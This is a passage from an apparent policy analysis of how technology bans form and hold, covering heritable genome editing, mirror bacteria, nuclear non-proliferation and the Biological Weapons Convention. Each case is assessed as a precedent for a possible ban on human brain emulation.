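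China then wrote a stronger ban. An amendment to its criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison in especially serious cases. A new civil code also requires research on human genes and embryos to respect health, ethics and the public interest. China passed these laws little more than two years after the scandal, whereas France took more than nine years to bar functional imaging from its courts. An identifiable victim and worldwide embarrassment seem to speed up legislation, and supporters of a pre-emptive ban on emulation cannot count on having either.

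Scientists disagreed about what should happen next. The summit's organisers condemned the experiment but said it was time to "define a rigorous, responsible translational pathway" toward clinical trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In *Nature*, Eric Lander, Feng Zhang, Emmanuelle Charpentier and others called for a moratorium on clinical use but supported laboratory research. In June 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he wanted to implant edited embryos too. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead.

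### How many countries forbid it

The most thorough count is a 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and colleagues in *The CRISPR Journal*. They looked at 106 countries and found relevant policies in 96. Of those, 75 prohibited using an edited embryo to start a pregnancy, though five allowed exceptions. No country explicitly permitted it. The other 21 either did not address the question or left their position unclear, and the remaining ten countries had no relevant policy.

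The count includes guidelines and treaties as well as criminal laws, so not all 75 countries with prohibitions could send a doctor to prison. An earlier survey of 39 countries in *Legal reflections* found that 25 banned editing by law and four by guidelines. Nine were ambiguous, and the United States alone was classed as merely "restrictive".

In 2014, before anyone had published an experiment using CRISPR on human embryos, 13 of 14 countries that allowed embryonic stem cell research already prohibited modifying the human germline, according to *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing*. Legislators had written broad rules against heritable genetic changes, often in the 1990s, and those rules covered CRISPR without amendment because they did not specify a method.

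### Companies, and a call for a ten-year moratorium

For several years after the scandal, nobody openly tried to bring edited embryos to the clinic. Then, in 2025, Cathy Tie and Eriona Hysolli founded Manhattan Genomics in New York, and Harrington launched Preventive in San Francisco. Palmgren's *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing* (2025) noted that November that neither company had disclosed which diseases it would target. A third company, Bootstrap Bio, was about 18 months old in June 2025 and was trying to raise money, according to Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025).

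Harrington complained on Michigan Public (2025) that people had been "burying our head in the sand" while the tools improved. Business Standard (2025) reported that Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A few investors can therefore restart work that most of a profession opposes, although $30 million is much less than the cost of a brain scan.

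The companies and their supporters looked abroad as well as to Congress. Business Standard, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Preventive was exploring the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries where Baylis and colleagues had found exceptions to the prohibitions. Harrington denied a claim that the company had already found a couple, and said it would not produce a baby until research showed the method was safe. Bootstrap Bio considered Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras, but for trials of gene editing in adults. At a conference in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry of the company Nucleostream suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and said that with enough money it would take 12 to 24 months.

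On May 27, 2025, three societies whose members develop gene and cell therapies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable human genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) argues that editing embryos is unsafe, that patients have no compelling need for it and that society has not agreed to it. The societies wanted countries to strengthen their laws, institutions to deny money and academic credit to anyone who broke the moratorium, and suppliers to restrict access to equipment and materials. The statement has no legal force, as BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* observed.

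These societies come from the industry closest to the banned practice. Their members treat patients by making genetic edits that children do not inherit, and they fear that a scandal over edited babies would discredit that work too. Cheap embryo editing might also one day reduce the need for some of their products, which can cost millions of dollars per patient. Whatever its motives, an established industry is helping to defend this ban. Connectomics laboratories might similarly defend a ban on emulation if it left their own work alone.

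Private licensing terms already restrict heritable genome editing. The Broad Institute, where researchers developed base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid any use of its CRISPR technologies to modify the human germline. A company that wants to sell heritable editing would have to get around these terms, but nonprofit institutions and government agencies need no licence for internal research, and patents expire.

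ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) repeated the call in November, in response to the companies. By then two of them were failing. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025 and Manhattan Genomics also closed, for reasons that included money and internal conflict, according to a *WIRED* report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie announced a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026 and said it would operate only in the United States.

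Scientific advances in 2026 favoured the companies. *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, July 2026) described two studies that had used base editing in early human embryos with unprecedented precision. Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who was not involved in either study, said she had thought the idea "a non-starter" six years earlier but now considered it possible. Other scientists warned that large obstacles remained. *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (Smith and Hunt, August 2026) restated the case for waiting at least ten years, whereas Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, had said in June 2025 that clinical use was three to five years away.

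### The American budget clause

The United States blocks clinical use of heritable genome editing through a paragraph in its annual spending laws. Normally, anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product in people must apply to the FDA for an exemption, and may begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. The paragraph forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The version for fiscal 2026, in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, also provides that any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received". Without that provision, a company might argue that it could start because 30 days had passed without an objection.

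The clause closes the only legal route to a trial. It does not itself make editing a crime or set a penalty, but a doctor who went ahead anyway would be breaking ordinary drug law. It has no effect on privately funded laboratory research, so Origin can edit cells from donated embryos in New York as long as nobody starts a pregnancy.

Robert Aderholt, a Republican congressman from Alabama, introduced the clause in 2015, and it became law on December 18 of that year. Cohen and Adashi (2016) pointed out in *The FDA is Prohibited From Going Germline* that it was due to expire at the end of the fiscal year. Congress has renewed it every year since. The clause would lapse if someone left it out of a long bill about farming and food and other members let the omission stand, so Congress could end it without voting to allow edited babies.

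This nearly happened in 2019. Sanford Bishop, a Democrat who chaired the responsible House subcommittee, removed the clause from the draft for fiscal 2020. Nita Lowey, who chaired the full committee, objected that the clause denied every application without considering its merits. Aderholt proposed it again, six months after the scandal in China, saying there were "too many unknowns, too many unintended consequences" (Scientific American), and Lowey and Bishop accepted it. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019), Bishop saw it as a safeguard until the committees that normally write health law could act, but Congress still relies on it seven years later.

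*Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) reported that the House passed a spending bill for fiscal 2027 on June 4, 2026, with the clause again in Section 734. The Senate had not released its version by September, so Congress passed a stopgap that funds the government until December 11, the next deadline for renewing the clause. The stopgap's text, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee as the *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, continues the previous year's funding under the same "authority and conditions", which carries the clause forward without mentioning embryos. Harvard University, in *Congress Extends Government Funding Through December 11* (2026), expected the president to sign the stopgap and counted 83 members of Congress who will not return in January.

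Inertia therefore works in the clause's favour as well as against it. Spending bills usually begin as copies of the previous year's, and a member who wants to delete the paragraph has to explain why. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science policy at Arizona State University, told Undark that the clause had "held a line" while people debated whether the halt should be permanent. But a determined committee chair could get it dropped in a year with no new scandal. Origin hopes for a similar change, and Tie told NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) that she wants to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift the ban. That would end the automatic refusal of trials, but the FDA would still have to approve any trial before it could begin.

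A fertility doctor has already got around the clause by going abroad. The clause also covers mitochondrial replacement, which moves a mother's nuclear DNA into a donor's egg to avoid diseases inherited through the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. In 2016 John Zhang, who practices in New York, announced the birth of a boy by this method. His team had made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico. The FDA sent him a warning letter the following year. Alta Charo, a legal scholar and bioethicist who advises government agencies and companies, told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism" would come next.

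### Demand, cost and durability

Heritable genome editing shows that a ban can hold after the technology becomes cheap. The editing tools became cheap around 2012 and thousands of clinics had the other equipment, but only one team is known to have used them to make babies. That is encouraging for supporters of a ban on emulation, who worry most about what happens when scanning becomes cheap. But the ban has not been tested against a cheap method that also works well. Nobody can currently promise parents a healthy edited or cloned child, so the law mostly forbids something a responsible doctor would refuse to do anyway.

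A failed attempt at human cloning or heritable genome editing produces a miscarriage or an injured child, which almost everyone finds appalling. The makers of a failed emulation might just delete a file before anyone else knew about it, even if the emulation could suffer. Horror at failed attempts has probably done much to deter people from cloning humans, but it would do less to deter them from emulating brains.

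The two cases also differ in demand, which may explain why only one of the bans has organised opponents. No serious lobby for reproductive cloning has formed in nearly thirty years. Editing attracted companies that wanted to change the law within about a decade of the clause's passage, before they had a product to sell. Strict medical need is too small a market to explain their interest. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described by Undark, estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who would pass the disease to every embryo. Other couples at risk can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. Even a dozen procedures a year at $5,000 each would bring in only $60,000.

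So investors must expect a larger market, which would include couples who produce few healthy embryos. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, whose family carries a mutation that leads to colorectal cancer. Repeated IVF had given them one healthy embryo, and they lost the pregnancy. They have donated three affected embryos to Origin and invested in it. Families like theirs attract sympathy, so they could persuade legislators more easily than a biotechnology company could.

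The rest of the market is enhancement. Berry told the Berkeley conference that there was little benefit in curing disease this way and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are really in the business of improving babies. Tie denies that this is true of Origin. Intelligence depends on so many genes that editing may never raise it much, but parents could pay to try long before anyone knew whether it worked.

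Public opinion would not clearly protect the ban. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, majorities in all 20 countries surveyed favoured gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would have at birth. But in 16 of those countries, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Majority support could therefore go to either side, depending on whether a campaign focused on sick children or designer babies.

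The demand for emulation might resemble either case. If other AI removes the commercial demand, a ban might face as little pressure as the one on cloning. But some customers would still want emulation in the hope of surviving death. A clone cannot offer that, and an edited embryo benefits someone else, so neither ban has had to withstand pressure from customers who believed their own lives depended on breaking it.

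## The campaign to stop mirror bacteria before anyone can make them

Supporters of an emulation ban want governments to act while the technology is still distant and expensive. Some biologists are already pushing for similarly early action against mirror bacteria, which nobody can make yet and probably nobody will be able to make for at least ten years.

### Why biologists fear them

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would have the opposite handedness. On its own, the cell would work as an ordinary bacterium does.

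Mirror bacteria would be dangerous to other life because living things detect and attack each other largely by molecular shape. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which mirror proteins resisted being cut up for display to immune cells and did not reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through the gut, lungs and skin, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it could not clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed the host. Animals and plants seem to share this weakness, so a single strain could infect an unusually wide range of species.

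Outside the body, the viruses that prey on ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to consume them. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural predators. Engineers could make the cells depend on a chemical found only in laboratories, but evolution or human error might defeat that safeguard, and someone could remove it on purpose. Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and farms, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

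No one has tested these predictions on a mirror bacterium, because none exists. *Mirror life at the crossroads* (Fujiwara, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chikara Furusawa, who studies microbial evolution, considers the global threat relatively low. He expects mirror bacteria to be short of nutrients, and they could not acquire genes from natural life, so they would adapt slowly. Zhu (2025), a leading maker of mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, points out that the complex sugars in cells vary more in handedness than proteins do. A whole mirror bacterium might therefore provoke a stronger immune response than isolated mirror proteins. Adamala and colleagues claim only that they "cannot rule out" deadly infections across a large share of plant and animal species. That possibility is still a strong reason for caution, because nobody could recall the bacteria once they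 had spread.

### How the warning began

A 1992 letter in *Science* warned that mirror life would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, as Smith (2025) recalled in *Opening remarks*. Enthusiasm for the idea nevertheless continued for decades. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis proposed in their book *Regenesis* (2012) that mirror life could form a separate industrial biology, safe from infection and unable to affect other organisms. In 2024, Church signed the warning against creating mirror life.

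David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, helped organise the group behind the warning almost two years before the warning came out. Most members doubted at first that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk. They hoped to find a fatal flaw in the argument but "could not find one", Relman said at an event described in CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell but gave it up the year before the warning appeared, according to The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn*.

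On December 12, 2024, 38 researchers, including two Nobel laureates, published their article in *Science* along with a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody be allowed to work toward creating mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away. Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that it might take 10 to 30 years.

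Drew Endy, a bioengineer and co-author, told Stanford University (2024) that an attempt to make mirror bacteria would cost about $500 million and that no one had yet organised one. He made essentially the window argument for speaking up before a single group or country tries it alone: "Ten years in advance is when you need to speak up and act."

Biologists had called for restraint once before, in 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), a blog post, points out that recombinant DNA promised enormous benefits while mirror organisms promise few, and that a ban on mirror life might have to be permanent. Asilomar shows that scientists will stop for some months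 while they write rules, but it is weak evidence that they would stop indefinitely. An indefinite stop would also go further than the ten-year moratorium that gene-therapy societies want on embryo editing.

### Conferences and commitments

Members of the group set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund to continue the discussion. At a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future work convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks, according to ECOticias. More than a hundred scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that summer, and others met in Manchester in September. More than 125 people attended an October meeting co-hosted by two American universities. Its aim was weaker than the one in *Science*. Participants discussed how governance could develop alongside the science, not whether the work should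 ever happen, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025).

The US National Academies held a workshop on September 29, 2025, and published its proceedings in 2026. The proceedings summarise what the speakers discussed and are not a recommendation from the academies. The Fund asked for the workshop, helped pay for the October meeting, and staffs a working group at the Carnegie Endowment that is drafting policies to prevent mirror life. Counting the meetings therefore overstates how broad the independent support is, though the Fund could not have forced any of these institutions to take part.

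Support from institutions still grew. *Nuclear Before Trinity* lists Sloan and Renaissance among the funders that have said they will not pay for research on mirror organisms. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium in 2025. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board judged the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high", according to the United Nations University. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, reports that an American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly called for national and international frameworks against mirror life, and that the British government committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks.

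None of these statements is binding on laboratories. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror life, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on American research rules.

### The American funding ban

The closest thing to a binding rule is a footnote in an American policy. On July 20, 2026, the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which mostly means experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. The footnote adds "creation of mirror organisms" to the definition. A laboratory that breaks the rules could lose its federal grants and be barred from new life-science funding for up to five years. The policy is due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

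Scientists must first judge whether their own proposals fall under the ban. Funding agencies then check those judgments, and an independent review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists say are not covered. The footnote does not specify which steps short of a finished organism would count as creating one, so agencies will have to decide that in their guidance.

Universities that take federal money must report dangerous research even when a private donor pays for it. Companies that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. The policy would therefore not stop a billionaire with $500 million to spend. The budget clause on embryo editing, by contrast, blocks clinical trials regardless of who pays for them.

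The mirror-life footnote is part of a policy that many scientists dislike for other reasons. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, feared it could be too loose or too strict. Forty projects that the government suspended in 2025 remain on hold, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A later president could withdraw the whole policy to free that research, which would also end the mirror-life rule. Supporters of an emulation ban would run the same risk if they attached it to a broader and less popular law.

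### Where to draw the line

Even researchers who oppose new limits rarely defend making a free-living mirror bacterium. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told *Nature* that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea, as quoted by BBC Science Focus. Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall, who have defended risky experiments on viruses, concluded in June 2026 that producing mirror organisms did not meet their criteria for acceptable research. Wain-Hobson, one of their critics, reports their conclusion in *More tedium to call out*.

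The dispute is mostly about the steps that come before making a mirror cell. The body breaks down mirror molecules slowly, so drugs made from them can last longer, and companies are developing dozens of candidates. Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on this work. They want to stop laboratories from making a complete set of the mirror genes or mirror proteins that a cell needs, and they want governments to consider monitoring sales of some mirror building blocks.

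Zhu thinks even this is premature. His laboratory spent nearly four years making one fragment of a mirror protein, the longest yet reported, and a cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components. He compares an early ban to outlawing alternating current long before anyone had electrified a city. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, similarly compared a ban to outlawing the transistor. Zhu also fears losing tools that are more complex than a single molecule but simpler than a cell. A mirror version of the machinery that makes proteins could greatly speed up drug discovery, but campaigners might see it as a step toward a mirror organism.

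Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes two founders or employees of companies that make mirror drugs. Sven Klussmann of Aptarion Biotech warned against restricting research too early, and David Van Valen of Aizen Therapeutics called most of the concerns "overblown". The proposed limits would exempt their products, but both still have a commercial reason to object, because monitoring could make their raw materials harder to buy and a cautious official might be suspicious of any mirror molecule.

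Zhu would treat the first assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts as a checkpoint. He argues that a mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to write rules and would know more by then. Outsiders could recognise when the checkpoint had been reached, but many more laboratories might have the relevant skills by the time legislators began work. Governments could partly avoid this problem by passing a law now that would take effect at the checkpoint.

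Opposition was stronger at a September 2025 meeting of the Japanese Society for Cell Synthesis Research, whose members have some of the most relevant expertise. According to Fujiwara and colleagues, a majority saw no problem with creating mirror entities that researchers could control, such as fragile artificial cells, if laboratories contained them rigorously. Most researchers resisted red lines once they imagined their own work being prohibited. Participants also warned that rules on new technologies are hard to remove later, citing the rules on genetic modification.

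Koichi Mikami, a social scientist at the meeting, doubted that a worldwide rule was achievable, because governments tend to keep regulation soft to help their biotechnology industries. He argued that scientists who call for regulation without working out how to achieve it are irresponsible too. His objection applies less to Adamala and colleagues, who named components to restrict, than to the many later statements that say only that nobody should make mirror life.

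### How the case compares with emulation

Mirror bacteria and human brain emulation may arrive at about the same time. Counting ten to thirty years from the 2024 warning gives 2034 to 2054 for mirror bacteria, and Schons expects the first human emulation in the late 2040s. Both dates are very uncertain, and one scientist at the Japanese meeting thought even a century might not be enough for mirror life. On cost alone, emulation should be easier to police, because many more governments, companies and rich individuals could afford to try making mirror bacteria. The $500 million for mirror bacteria is only an eighth of the lowest estimate for scanning a human brain.

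No laboratory can yet make mirror bacteria or emulate a brain. Dozens of groups make mirror molecules, but the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria do not believe anyone is now actively trying to make them, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. A small field already works on brain emulation, and Eon Systems openly plans to emulate a mouse. A ban on emulation would therefore meet opposition from people already doing the work, while a ban on mirror bacteria would interrupt almost no current projects.

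The larger difference is that an escaped mirror bacterium could kill the people who made it and their fellow citizens, which gives even rival governments a reason to cooperate. The harms of emulation would fall mostly on the emulations and on displaced workers rather than on the builder, so a government could believe every warning about emulation and still want to develop it first.

Society would also lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without them. A participant at the Japanese meeting suggested that the ban on human cloning had held because cloning also offered limited benefits. A ban on emulation might similarly leave connectomics as an alternative, but not for people who hope to survive death by being emulated.

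### Restraint from inside the field

Adamala's warning is persuasive partly because she abandoned her own project. Researchers who have changed their minds can also tell officials which materials matter and which work is harmless. Their help does not guarantee that a campaign will succeed. Ai Hasegawa, an artist who spoke at the Japanese meeting, recalled the open letter of March 2023 that asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, after which development intensified. AI companies had products to sell and competitors to beat, whereas no business depends on mirror bacteria.

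It is unclear whether any emulation researchers have asked for a similar halt. Metzinger wants a moratorium on conscious machines, but he is a philosopher, not an emulation researcher. Sandberg, who does work in the field, has argued in a paper with Eckersley that emulation would be safer if it were developed sooner, and Zanichelli and colleagues want more people to join the field.

Some emulation researchers might change their minds, as most of the biologists did after studying the risks closely. A government could pay researchers in the field to do a similar study before it drafted a ban, but they might reach Eckersley and Sandberg's conclusion instead.

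## Nuclear and biological weapons, with and without inspection

Biologists can agree not to make mirror bacteria, but they cannot bind a government that wants a technology for its armed forces. Diplomats wrote two treaties with such governments in mind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 forbids most countries to acquire nuclear weapons and requires them to admit inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids all its members to possess biological weapons but provides no inspectors.

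The treaties also deal with different physical problems. Every nuclear weapon contains a material that takes large industrial plants to make. That material is a chokepoint, something scarce that a technology needs and that governments can watch or withhold. Biological weapons have no obvious equivalent, because much of the equipment used to make them is also used to make vaccines. Comparing the treaties gives some idea of how much inspectors and a chokepoint help a ban, though it cannot separate the two effects cleanly.

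### Counting fissile material

The NPT came into force in 1970 and now has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The five countries that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their arsenals but promise to pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They may build nuclear power stations, but must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert material to weapons.

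The chokepoint for nuclear weapons is fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a country has to make in an industrial plant. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on its wartime bomb project, and more than four fifths of that went to the two sites that produced the material. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for about 4%.

In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory used two young physicists with no access to secrets to test whether a lack of knowledge would stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Burr (2003), in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, concluded that the main barrier was access to fissile material. He also quotes General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project and testified in 1945 that "the big secret" was that the bomb had worked. The first convincing emulation of a mouse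 would similarly reveal that brain emulation can work.

Inspection works like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material and the plants that handle it, and the operators record everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors compare these records with each plant's design, then measure and sample the material themselves. Between visits they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that these steps depend on one another, so a political promise cannot replace any of them. If the figures do not match and the government cannot explain why, the agency's board can refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency itself cannot punish anyone, so inspection mainly warns other governments in time to act.

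In *The President's News Conference* (1963), President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four. He thought a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25. There are nine today, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

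Subtracting today's nine nuclear powers from Kennedy's 25 doesn't show how many arsenals the NPT prevented. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen "unless we are successful", and a president seeking support for a treaty has reason to mention the worst case. Even so, in more than sixty years only five countries have joined the original four and kept their weapons, far fewer than many well-informed people feared.

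### How governments got round the treaty

Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it by building weapons. India tested its first device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling nuclear equipment. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, persuaded the group to exempt India from its main rule. Countries that had given up the option of a bomb in return for nuclear trade could see India getting much of that trade while keeping its weapons.

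Iraq joined the NPT and passed inspections for years because inspectors visited only the places it had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council authorised inspectors to go anywhere. They found a large secret programme, parts of which had operated at a site they had been visiting regularly. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but the NPT does not require it.

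North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their samples suggested that it had produced more plutonium than it had declared. The government threatened to leave the treaty, then froze its reactor under a 1994 agreement with the United States. When that agreement collapsed in 2002, it expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT, which allows any member to leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. It tested a weapon in 2006. The United States was unwilling to risk a war in which North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and China was unwilling to let its neighbour collapse. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has around 60 warheads and enough material for at least 30 more.

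A private network also weakened export controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He helped Pakistan build its enrichment plant. From the late 1980s his network sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Workshops in several countries made the parts, so no single supplier needed to see the whole order. In 2003 Western intelligence agencies had a ship stopped that was carrying Malaysian-made centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on television two months later. Investigators found that the network had digitised many of its designs, and they could not establish how many copies existed.

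Centrifuges also made the chokepoint harder to monitor. The main wartime enrichment building in Tennessee was about half a mile long and used enormous amounts of electricity. A centrifuge plant needs a small fraction of that power and can fit inside a mountain. Iran built one this way near the city of Qom, which the American, British and French governments revealed in 2009. Engineers had developed centrifuges largely to make fuel for power stations more cheaply, but the technology also made the treaty harder to enforce.

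### The nuclear treaty in 2026

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A ban with an end date can therefore become permanent if enough governments still want it when that date arrives.

The members now struggle to agree on anything further. They meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The drafters had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The next conference will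 be in 2031.

Analysts disagree about how much this matters. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) treats the failure as a sign of strain on the whole system. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also deadlocked over a single regional issue, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Failure to agree on a document does not cancel anyone's obligations. Experts cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) expected the treaty to survive with less legitimacy.

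The nuclear powers' conduct may do more damage. In February 2026 the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired without a successor. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states held 12,187 warheads in January and expects the total to start rising after decades of decline. The five recognised nuclear powers agreed on little else at the conference but, according to Flatoff and Kimball, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Other countries accepted a permanent ban on having nuclear weapons partly in exchange for those commitments.

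Inspection has broken down in Iran. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The agency no longer knows how much there is or where it is. A second war, which began in February 2026, brought further strikes on nuclear sites. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities. That month, the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material.

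*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19. Iran denies wanting a bomb, and Libnanews notes that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. It also reports that Iran declared an enrichment facility at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the attacks began, and they still do not know exactly where the facility is.

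The attacks damaged the plants and cut off the most reliable information outsiders had about Iran's uranium. Other governments might conclude that letting inspectors in did not protect Iran, while North Korea left the treaty, built weapons and has not been bombed. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people, including some world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

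### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The same microbe may therefore be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme, depending largely on what its owners intend.

The negotiators left inspections out of the Biological Weapons Convention for several reasons. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his advisers thought they were of limited military use to a country with nuclear weapons. Western officials doubted that inspections would work, and the Soviet government had long resisted foreign inspections on its territory. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto,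 as Russia does now.

The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three official sponsors, along with Britain and the United States. It already had a military biological weapons programme, and it greatly expanded that programme after signing. Around 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked like an ordinary pharmaceutical organisation and did some real civilian work. At its peak in the 1980s, the whole programme employed up to about 60,000 people at dozens of sites, by some estimates.

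In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but could not send anyone to investigate, and some American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin had acknowledged that the military was responsible, Meselson took a team to the city. They used interviews, gravestones and an official list of the dead to work out where the victims had been in early April, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Even with dozens of deaths in a city of more than a million people, outsiders took over a decade to establish that the weapons programme was to blame.

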